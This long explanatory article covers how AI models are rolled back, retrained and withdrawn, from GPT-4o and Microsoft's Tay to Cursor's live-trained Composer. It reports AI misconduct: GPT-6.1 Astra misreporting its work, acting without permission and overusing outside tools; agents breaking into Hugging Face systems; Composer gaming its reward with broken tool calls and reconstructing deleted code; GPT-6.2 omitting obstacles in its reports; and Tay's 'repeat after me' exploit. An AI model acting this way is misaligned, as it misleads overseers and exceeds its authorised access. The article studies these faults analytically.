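On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without advance notice, withdrew at least eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. The old models disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5, and existing conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. According to Willison, one aim was to spare people from choosing among models with confusing names. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which lets other companies' programs use OpenAI's models.

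Many users objected immediately. One wrote on Reddit that people relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, emotional nuance, role-play and other long conversations, and that GPT-5's differences affected their ability to work and create as usual. Another, whose post drew 10,000 upvotes, said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human", according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The complaints were enough to change OpenAI's mind, though they came only from those who cared enough to post, out of some 700 million weekly users, and don't show how common the feeling was.

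Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on Reddit on Friday 8 August to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. Platformer dates the promise to Sunday, but Willison had copied the Reddit post on Friday. On Tuesday 12 August Altman announced that the model was available again to all paying users, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) also reported. Free users did not get it back, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch. Roytburg's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (2025) connects this remark with complaints about the new model's colder manner.

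OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT five days after withdrawing it. The company could do this so quickly because the model was still running for API customers, so it only had to add the model back to ChatGPT's menu.

The April rollback restored the old weights and left the newer memories in place. In August, users kept their old conversations, which now opened in GPT-5, but lost the weights that had generated the replies. If stored text could carry over a model's manner, GPT-5 should have sounded familiar in a long-running chat. Evidently it didn't to the people who complained. The manner they were attached to depended on the weights, and an operator who changes the weights changes it for everyone on the same day.

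Altman wrote on 11 August that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology, and according to Tom's Guide he was uneasy about it. This attachment makes it harder to decide which version is good. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style, which OpenAI had spent late April reducing after it became excessive. Some of what users missed in August was probably what the company considered a fault. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, pointed out that ChatGPT arguably should be more careful when people ask it for life advice, but that someone who already relies on it could suffer from losing that support without warning.

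Keeping an old model in service also costs money. When Altman listed the older models that paying users could have again, he restricted GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers because it "costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models. Storing a checkpoint on disk is cheap, but answering questions with it takes chips that could be running a newer model.

### Retirement in February 2026

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier tone and adjust the warmth. Most use had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o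 each day.

That share is small partly because OpenAI let only paying customers choose the model, so the percentage would be higher among those customers. OpenAI didn't say how many users it was counting, but 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users it had the previous August would be 700,000 people.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in stages. Business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular purpose. Old conversations moved to newer models by default, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company was still offering GPT-4o through the API in June 2026.

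OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o through something close to the parallel change that database engineers use. It ran the old model beside the new one for six months, moved most users across, and then removed the old one. In August it had tried to make the switch in a day. The slower method gave users time to adapt and gave OpenAI time to put some of what they missed into the replacement, though some users still lost the model against their wishes. The weights still exist, so a rollback remains technically easy, but only OpenAI can decide on one, and by 2026 most of the model's users had adapted to something else.

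### September 2026: a version that OpenAI did not release

After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, including problems with deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It blocked a launch in September 2026. Its most advanced model, GPT-6 Astra, had already been in service since 3 September. OpenAI had tested whether that model would exceed its instructions when a task was difficult or impossible. It built the test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol running without its usual safeguards.

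OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, and the company confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Citing the Journal, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model did not always tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

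The update had also improved the model by making it less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task gets difficult. An update in April 2025 had likewise weakened one aspect of a model while aiming at something users wanted. In 2026, however, OpenAI's tests measured what had got worse, and the company acted on the result. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI would investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model for later versions.

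OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 before release, so GPT-6 Astra stayed in service and there was nothing to restore. No customer had built a workflow around GPT-6.1 or grown fond of it, and it had written no notes to any user's saved memory. Rejecting a version before release removes most of the conditions for rollback because the version in use is still the one that the company tested.

It works only if the tests find the fault, and OpenAI's tests failed to do so in April 2025. The tests must also stay contained, because a model can have external effects during training and testing even if it is never released. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) notes that an experimental OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health system's database, but does not identify the model as GPT-6.1. OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems that autumn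 and resumed after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes findings from the system card, the safety document that OpenAI publishes with a model. GPT-6.2 performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI released it even though this resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from release.

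## Microsoft Tay and other early chatbots that learned from their users

The fault in GPT-4o came with a release that OpenAI could withdraw. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, is the standard example of a system whose behavior worsens through use instead. Within a day it was posting praise of Hitler. Most of the worst tweets seem to have come from a command that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, which requires no learning, so the public evidence is weak for the usual explanation that abusive users taught it to post them.

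### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search engine team built Tay to study "conversational understanding" and to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. They used public data and material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. According to Tay's website, as quoted by Snopes (2016), "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people.

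Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, later described the preparations in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The team built in a lot of filtering, ran user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Such tests show how a bot responds to people who want a pleasant chat, but not necessarily how it responds to people who try to make it say offensive things.

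Tay went live on Wednesday 23 March. In 16 hours it sent over 96,000 tweets, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, or about 100 a minute, far too many for staff to read before they went out. Shortly after midnight it signed off with a tweet about needing sleep. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets, including a call for genocide and an insult that another user had prompted, aimed at Zoe Quinn, a frequent target of online harassment. Deleting a tweet is only a partial compensating action, since Quinn had already seen the insult and posted a screenshot of it.

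On Friday Lee wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" and took full responsibility. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that he did not say what the vulnerability was.

### "Repeat after me"

Outsiders soon found a plausible explanation for how Tay was corrupted. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Members of /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan, started baiting Tay at 11:00. They got some laughs but, in Thomas's view, did not corrupt it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post whatever he typed after the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody published instructions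 on /pol/.

Thomas thought the command was too much like an order to have emerged from a system trained for chat. He guessed that developers had written it as a rule and forgotten to remove it, and he later concluded that Tay used ALICE, an open-source library of chatbot rules, or something like it. He had no access to Tay's code, but BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduced an exchange that fits his account. A user tried to provoke an antisemitic remark, and Tay declined to comment on such issues. The user then typed "repeat after me", and Tay posted the remark. BuzzFeed News presented this as trolls teaching Tay hate speech, but since Tay had just declined, it was probably following the command and had not learned anything from the exchange.

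It is less clear how much of the abuse users dictated. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes about computer security, analysed tens of thousands of tweets and concluded in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that the abuse was "almost always" dictated. He published only a small, non-random sample, so nobody can check the proportion. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), also based on a search of the tweets, attributed only "many" of the nastiest to dictation. Trolls often shared screenshots that left out the command, which made dictated tweets look spontaneous, and Microsoft's deletions made the original threads harder to find.

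Tay also posted some offensive tweets that users had not dictated. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also tweeted "i love feminism now". Anyone who thinks Tay learned its abuse has to rely on undictated tweets like these.

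### What the learning claim requires

Saying that users corrupted Tay means that what they typed in its first 16 hours made its replies worse than those it would have given to the same messages at launch. This doesn't apply to dictated tweets, in which Tay simply repeated the user's words, as it would have done at launch.

For the other tweets, the claim is true only if three conditions were met. Tay's software had to store users' messages or train on them, and use the result within hours. That material had to affect replies to other people, not only to the users who sent it. And the offensive replies had to be absent or rarer before launch.

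Microsoft gave some support to the first of these. Besides the slogan on the website, it told Business Insider that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Dennis Mortensen, who ran a company selling an automated assistant, guessed that Tay added its conversations to a "living corpus" from which it drew replies, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. But "learns" could equally have meant that researchers would study the logs and train a better model later. In an anonymous, unconfirmed comment on Thomas's blog, someone who claimed to have worked on an early version wrote that Tay was closer to a search engine than to AI.

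The third requirement looks the most doubtful. *TayAndYou*, a post on the machine-learning blog Smerity.com, shows that one of Tay's witty replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. It argues that most of the replies that drew attention, clever or offensive, were probably near-copies of old text. If that is right, the abuse was in the training data before launch, and Tay may have learned nothing on Twitter. The post proves copying for very few tweets, but copying explains Tay's contradictory remarks about feminism at least as well as learning does, since a large collection of tweets contains conflicting opinions.

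Thomas first wrote that dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system, and that Tay reused and reinforced them. He withdrew the claim the same day, having found no evidence that any such phrase came up again later. It still appears in reference works. The Adversarial Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, lists the case as poisoned training data and cites Lee's post, which doesn't mention training data. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a similar catalogue by the American non-profit MITRE, states that attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset.

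Microsoft could have found out whether users had changed Tay by asking the launch version and the final version the same few hundred questions, several times each to allow for chance. If it ran this test, it never published the results. It also never disclosed how Tay produced its replies, whether anything in Tay changed between launch and shutdown, or whether it had kept a copy of the launch version. Microsoft declined to comment when NPR asked how it had written Tay's algorithm (*Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet*, 2016). The case therefore shows that users can make a public chatbot post terrible things, but not whether they changed the chatbot in doing so.

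### Why restoring Tay would not have helped

If Microsoft had a copy of Tay from the morning of 23 March, as a software company normally would, restoring it would have produced (W_0, A_0, M_0, C_0, E_t), with every part of Tay back in its original state and only the outside world changed. The instructions were still on 4chan, as were the people who had read them. Nearly six hours passed between the first thread on /pol/ and the discovery of the command, but a restored Tay would have had no such delay.

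If the trouble came from users dictating phrases for Tay to repeat, a restored version would have repeated the same phrases that evening. If it came from learning, a rollback would have erased what the trolls had taught Tay, but they could have taught it again, and Microsoft would have needed to restore it every few hours for as long as they stayed interested. Either way, a rollback would have repaired the damage without removing the cause, which was in the design that Microsoft had tested and approved. Microsoft also had no earlier public version that had behaved tolerably for a year, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It may have saved the launch version, but that version was never known to behave well with hostile users.

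Removing the command would have been a quick repair, and Lee said that engineers were working on the specific vulnerability. But he said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could "better anticipate malicious intent", which was harder. Microsoft could wait because Tay was an experiment in entertainment, and hardly anyone can have come to depend on it in a day.

Tay returned once, on 30 March, when it began tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, apparently in reply to itself. The tweets flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, Fortune (2016) reported. Know Your Meme counts 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, nearly three times the average rate of the first day. Microsoft said it had put the bot online by accident during testing, and made the account private.

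In December 2016 Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, on the messaging service Kik. Zo was built to avoid sensitive subjects. It refused to continue a conversation if a user mentioned the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah in any tone, though it would discuss Christianity. Even so, it told a reporter in 2017 that the Qur'an was "very violent". Microsoft had fixed forward rather than rolling Tay back, but Zo's restrictions also shut down harmless conversations. Microsoft closed Zo in 2019.

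### Cleverbot and Xiaoice

Some older chatbots did learn from their users. Rollo Carpenter, a British programmer, put Jabberwacky on the web in 1997 and later developed it into Cleverbot. Neither relied on a script. When a person types a line, Cleverbot searches its saved conversations for a time when it said something similar, and repeats the human's reply. If Cleverbot once asked someone "Do you like dogs?" and the person replied "No, they smell", the next user to ask about dogs may get the same reply.

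Cleverbot's design meets every requirement that is in doubt for Tay. It stores words from users that it did not already have, and it uses them in conversations with everyone. It is also relatively easy to repair. Each borrowed line is a separate record, so an operator who logs the source of each line can delete everything a particular person contributed and leave the rest. Some of the damage may remain, because Cleverbot will also have saved other users' replies to the bad lines.

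Thomas's blog describes a small case in which the operator left the lines in. A developer wrote on the forum Hacker News that his own chatbot had turned "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He checked the logs and traced the change to one vitriolic user. He decided not to wipe the bot, to see whether it would recover. After a few months of other conversations it was much less racist, but it still occasionally said something offensive, because the new material had diluted the old without removing it. This is one person's account of a hobby project, but he identified the source of the change, which nobody has done publicly for Tay.

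Xiaoice, the chatbot that Microsoft released in China in 2014, combined this kind of reuse with a large audience, which Lee put at some 40 million users. Its engineers reported in 2018 that they had collected more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies, and that Xiaoice now took 70% of its responses from its own past conversations. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in a book that Tay was Xiaoice under a new name, according to NDTV. If the software was much the same, Microsoft launched Tay after nearly two years of good experience with it, all in a different country. Gizmodo reports that, according to Smith and his co-author, people in China typically spent 15 to 20 minutes telling Xiaoice about their day, their problems and their hopes. On Twitter, a crowd of users competed to make Tay say the worst thing possible. Like Knight's old trading code, the design had a clean record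 only with the inputs it had received so far. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed Xiaoice from the messaging service QQ after it gave answers that critics considered unpatriotic.

### BlenderBot 3 and learning in the presence of trolls

In August 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights that could search the internet. The company opened it to the American public partly to collect conversations for training, and users could mark a reply as bad and give a reason. Within days the press reported that BlenderBot 3 had repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and claims that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. The headlines resembled those about Tay, but in this case it is known that Meta did not update the weights during conversations, so the replies came from earlier training, from web searches or from what the user had just typed.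 Meta left the bot online and reported that users had flagged 0.11% of its responses as inappropriate, a figure that omits any inappropriate responses users did not flag.

The harder task was to train on these conversations without training on the abuse. Da Ju and colleagues at Meta studied this problem in *Learning from Data in the Mixed Adversarial Non-Adversarial Case* (2022). In their benchmark, a model learns to tell safe messages from toxic ones using examples labelled by users, some of whom are trolls who mislabel them on purpose. One way to catch bad labels is cross-checking, in which the researchers train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the labels of the rest, and flag examples where the prediction and the user's label disagree. They could then discard individual flagged examples, or count the flags for each user and exclude suspicious users.

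A hypothetical example shows why it helps to judge users by several labels instead of judging each label alone. Suppose that one user in five is a troll who reverses every label, that the other users always label correctly, and that the model checking the labels is right 80% of the time. The model will dispute 20% of the honest users' labels and 80% of the trolls'. Out of 100 labels, 80 come from honest users and 20 from trolls, and each group produces 16 disputed labels. A disputed label is therefore equally likely to come from an honest user or a troll. If each user instead supplies ten labels, and the system discards anyone with six or more disputed labels, it removes about 97% of the trolls and fewer than 1% of the honest users, provided the model's errors are independent.

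Ju and colleagues found that methods working at the level of the user did best across a range of settings, with similar results on real conversations from a deployed chatbot. But these methods can't build up a record on a troll who opens a new account for every message. If trolls supply most of the data, the checking model learns from them and starts to treat everyone else's messages as suspect. These methods also wouldn't have protected Tay from dictation, which doesn't pass through training.

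In 2023 Meta released BlenderBot 3x, trained on conversations and feedback from the public version of BlenderBot 3 with techniques meant to learn from helpful users and not from those who tried to trick the model. Meta's researchers reported that people preferred it to BlenderBot 3 and that it gave safer responses in difficult conversations. Because the learning took place between releases, Meta could compare the new model with BlenderBot 3 and go back to the old one if necessary. Cursor also collects data and changes the weights in separate steps, but it repeats the cycle every few hours, which leaves much less time for comparison.

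## Cursor's coding models, retrained every few hours on live use

Cursor is probably the clearest public example of a company that keeps changing a language model's weights in response to live use. It has done this with two coding models, Tab and Composer. Tab is a small, fast model that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Composer is a much larger model that works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code to complete a task the programmer describes.

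Cursor calls its method real-time RL. RL is short for reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that OpenAI also used to update GPT-4o.

### Tab and the choice to suggest nothing

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, over 400 million times a day, so Cursor has plenty of evidence about which suggestions people want. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor can score an accepted suggestion 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

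0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only when p is over 25%, so training on this reward teaches Tab to show nothing when acceptance is unlikely. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible edits elsewhere in the code.

The method needs on-policy data, meaning data generated by the version of the model being trained. After an update, reactions to the old version's suggestions can't be used to compute the next one, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect reactions again. In September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

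### The five-hour cycle

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the same approach for Composer in March 2026. One cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor's software records how people respond to the version in service, over billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).
2. Cursor turns these responses into rewards.
3. A training program uses the rewards to adjust all the weights, which produces a new checkpoint.
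4. Cursor runs the checkpoint through tests and looks for significant regressions, meaning things it does worse than the version before. The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and users' responses to it start the next cycle.

The process takes about five hours, which allows four or five releases a day. Cursor released the new checkpoints through Auto, the setting that chooses a model for the user.

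Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments before release. Computers are fairly easy to simulate, but programmers are harder, and live use supplies real programmers. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, added in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect a simulated environment and behaves differently there.

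Live training also has drawbacks. In a simulation, the company can have a model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, but a real user's request allows only one attempt, and a customer has to deal with it if it goes badly. Cassano said that Composer must already be good before live training begins, because people stop using a bad model and so provide no feedback.

### What the A/B tests measured

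Jackson and colleagues reported that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. They did not give the starting levels, the number of users, the length of the tests or the margin of error. If the changes are relative and 80% of edits stayed before, for example, about 82% would have stayed afterwards.

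Whether an edit stays in the code is useful evidence of its correctness, but not proof. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that people also accept code because fixing it would be more work than leaving it. Another suggested checking whether the code was still running two months later and how many incidents it had caused. Even long persistence can mislead, since Knight's Power Peg code stayed on its servers for nine years after the firm stopped using it. The measure can also improve if a model attempts fewer difficult edits.

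None of the three figures measures security flaws or responses to dangerous requests. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists additional tests for the next model, covering ambiguous prompts, following instructions, questions that call for no edit, code quality and interruptions by the user. The list, which may be incomplete, doesn't include safety. Laboratory agents that learn from their own work have lost some of their safety behaviour, and these measurements wouldn't reveal a similar loss in Composer.

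### Broken tool calls and avoided edits

Reward hacking happens when a model earns a good reward in a way its developers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer's live training.

One case involved tool calls, the structured requests Composer uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward for failing.

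An example with invented numbers shows how training could produce this habit. Suppose that on a hard task Composer sends a valid call 98% of the time and a broken one 2% of the time. The valid attempts mostly fail, and each failure makes valid attempts less likely. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so broken calls become more likely. Training doesn't reverse this, because Cursor discarded the examples with broken calls. Cursor fixed the fault by counting them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they noticed the fault or how long it lasted.

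In the other case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Tab also receives zero reward for doing nothing, but Cursor wants Tab to do nothing when it is unsure, whereas Composer's users have asked for work. Cursor does want Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward didn't penalise asking too many questions, so the editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

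In both cases Cursor corrected the reward and kept training the current model. Jackson and colleagues don't mention restoring an earlier checkpoint. Continuing was probably sensible, since the corrected reward trains the bad habit away over the next cycles and the model keeps everything else it has learned.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to hide, because real users complain when a model cheats, whereas a simulation gives it a higher score. Cursor can use each complaint to correct the training. This works for faults that users notice and dislike. It wouldn't have helped much with GPT-4o in April 2025, when users in the A/B test seemed to like the flattering model.

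It also might not catch deliberate manipulation. Another commenter on Hacker News asked whether a small group of users could keep choosing a malicious software library until Composer began recommending it to everyone. The user-level checks that Meta's researchers tested against trolls might help, but Jackson and colleagues do not describe any such defence.

### Finding the last good checkpoint

Each training cycle ends with a fixed version, so in principle Cursor can undo an obviously bad release by restoring the previous one, losing about five hours of learning.

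A fault that goes unnoticed for longer is harder to deal with. A five-hour cycle produces 144 checkpoints in 30 days. Suppose a fault enters at checkpoint 40 and somebody notices it at checkpoint 100, twelve and a half days later. If Cursor has saved every checkpoint and can write a test for the fault, engineers can find where it began without testing all 100. They can use binary search, testing the middle checkpoint, discarding the half that cannot contain the start of the fault, and repeating.

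| Test | Checkpoint | Result | The fault began somewhere in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Faulty | 1–50 |
| 2 | 25 | Good | 26–50 |
| 3 | 37 | Good | 38–50 |
| 4 | 43 | Faulty | 38–43 |
| 5 | 40 | Faulty | 38–40 |
| 6 | 38 | Good | 39–40 |
| 7 | 39 | Good | 40 |

Seven tests identify checkpoint 39 as the last good one, but only if every result is right. A wrong result early on sends the search into the wrong half, and no later test corrects it. If each test is right 95% of the time, all seven are right only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷), so engineers would want to repeat the important ones.

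Binary search also relies on the fault appearing abruptly. Suppose instead that Composer misbehaves on 2% of tasks up to checkpoint 40, and that the rate then rises by 0.1 percentage points with each checkpoint, reaching 8% at checkpoint 100. If engineers count a checkpoint as faulty at 5% or more, even a search with perfect measurements returns checkpoint 69, where the rate is 4.9%. Restoring it removes only about half of the increase, and if Cursor keeps training with the same reward, the rate is back at 8% in less than a week.

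A stricter limit would need much larger tests. At checkpoint 45 the rate is 2.5%, and reliably distinguishing that from 2% takes roughly 14,000 attempts with each version.

Such a fault could pass the tests before each release. Jackson and colleagues describe those tests as a guard against a new version that is worse than the previous one, but a difference of 0.1 points between consecutive versions is far too small to detect, so all 60 releases would pass. If Cursor also compared each version with a fixed one from the start of the month, the accumulated rise of 6 points would be easy to see. The decline in Composer's editing rate may have been a gradual fault of this sort, which would explain why Cursor noticed it in a chart over time.

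Even after a successful search, going back to checkpoint 39 discards 61 checkpoints and nearly 13 days of learning, which Cursor can't simply replay without the fault. Users in those days were reacting to answers from checkpoints 40 to 100, so their reactions are not on-policy for a model restarted from checkpoint 39. Cursor could recalculate the rewards with a corrected formula and reuse the old data, but Jackson and colleagues say that off-policy training is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Otherwise Cursor has to collect new reactions from live users, which takes another 13 days at the same pace.

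The scaffold may also have changed in the meantime. Cassano said that training teaches Composer the behaviour of Cursor's tools so thoroughly that the model would work even without a prompt. Checkpoint 39 would therefore be suited to the tools that Cursor had in the first week or so of training. A commenter on Hacker News predicted that a model trained on one version of the tools would perform badly with the next. When Cursor tested Composer 2 during training, it ran a fixed copy of its servers and editor for each test. Saving such a copy with every live checkpoint would let Cursor restore the tools and the weights together.

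### Keeping and pinning old versions

In its posts on Tab and Composer and in the technical report, Cursor has not said how long it keeps its live checkpoints or whether a customer can pin one (stay on a chosen version while others move on). It may retain them and allow pinning without having announced either.

Cursor has the technical means to restore earlier weights. During Composer 2's main training run, it saved the weights at every step to recover from hardware failures. A full copy takes up about a terabyte, but each step changes the weights only slightly, so Cursor sent its other computing centres just the differences, a few gigabytes at a time. Those centres rebuilt the exact weights by applying the differences in order, much as PostgreSQL replays its log of changes onto a base backup. Cassano said that Cursor uses the same technology to deliver its live updates.

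Storage shouldn't be a serious obstacle. A month of full copies would take up 144 terabytes, which costs little compared with the chips that train and run the model. Which copies the company deletes matters more. If Cursor kept only the latest ten, the oldest would be number 91 when somebody noticed the fault, and all ten would be faulty. If it kept one in five, the engineers would have 20 to search and would need at most five tests. They would restore checkpoint 35 instead of 39 and lose another 20 hours of learning.

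Pinning would mainly benefit customers who want predictable behaviour. On Hacker News one person asked how a model that changes every five hours could stay consistent through a long coding session, and another compared this to debugging against a moving target. A third asked why anybody needed consistency. One good reason is that a company that has tested its procedures with one version would have to retest them with the next.

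If Cursor let customers pin a version, it would need separate chips for each pinned version, and those customers' reactions would be off-policy for the current one. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, and each would have its own series of checkpoints to test and store.

### Composer 2, Composer 2.5 and the sale to SpaceX

Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, rather than from Composer 1.5's weights. It trained Kimi K2.5 further on code and then used reinforcement learning in simulation. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5.

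What Composer 1.5 learned from its users could therefore reach Composer 2 only through data and the design of the rewards. Starting fresh discards learning, but it also limits drift. A fault that enters the weights during live use disappears when Cursor replaces the model, unless training with the same reward reintroduces it. Soon after Composer 2's release, Cassano said that Cursor was still shipping updates trained on live use every few hours.

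In May the company released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi base but trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, which are exercises generated by Cursor. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, these tasks led to further reward hacking. In some of them, Composer had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. It once worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring tools.

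With Composer 2.5, Cursor also introduced a more precise way of correcting a model. An ordinary reward scores a whole session, so one bad tool call among hundreds of good ones barely affects the score. With the new method, Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and records how the hint changes the model's response. It then trains the model to respond that way without the hint. Cursor used this method during the main training run. If it also works on live models, it would make fixing forward more attractive, because engineers could correct one habit with less effect on the rest of the model's behavior.

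In April, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work (DeepLearning.AI, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*). Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the sale was complete. The two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 together, which Cursor called the first model it had built for more than software engineering (Engadget, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, 2026). SpaceX has since merged the product and model teams (Exame, *Cursor vira Grok Build*, 2026), and on 30 November it renamed the editor Grok Build.

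Cursor did not mention real-time RL when it released Composer 2.5 or when it announced the sale, so it is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continues. If SpaceX extended real-time RL to the Grok models, the feedback would probably be less reliable. A programmer can run code within minutes, but someone who asks for a market analysis may not learn for months that it was wrong.

Users who dislike a new Composer checkpoint can still switch to another company's model, which is their closest known alternative to pinning an older checkpoint. This option depends on contracts between the companies. The editor still offers models from Anthropic and Google, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). OpenAI had planned to cut off access to its models on 12 November, but that day it temporarily extended access without giving an end date.

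## Experiments in which agents' own learning weakened their safety behaviour

Cursor has published figures on whether programmers keep Composer's edits, but none on how the model's responses to dangerous requests change as it learns. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and several universities, measured this in other agents that learn from their own work. The agents got better at their tasks but usually became less safe. The researchers call the harmful changes "misevolution", which can happen without an attacker.

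They divide an agent into its model, memory, tools and workflow. After each task, an update rule f changes one or more of these:

S_{i+1} = f(S_i, τ_i, r_i)

Here S_i is the agent's state before task i, τ_i is the record of what it did, and r_i is the feedback it received. Designers choose f to improve task performance, so refusals can disappear without affecting the score the designers track.

### Self-training

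In a method called Absolute Zero, a language model sets itself coding problems and tries to solve them, and a Python program checks the answers. Shao and colleagues took four open models that other researchers had trained this way and compared each with the version it started from. All four became less safe on every set of harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of 400 requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. For a coding model with 7 billion weights, it fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. The same model's refusal rate on 160 requests for malicious software fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, or one request.

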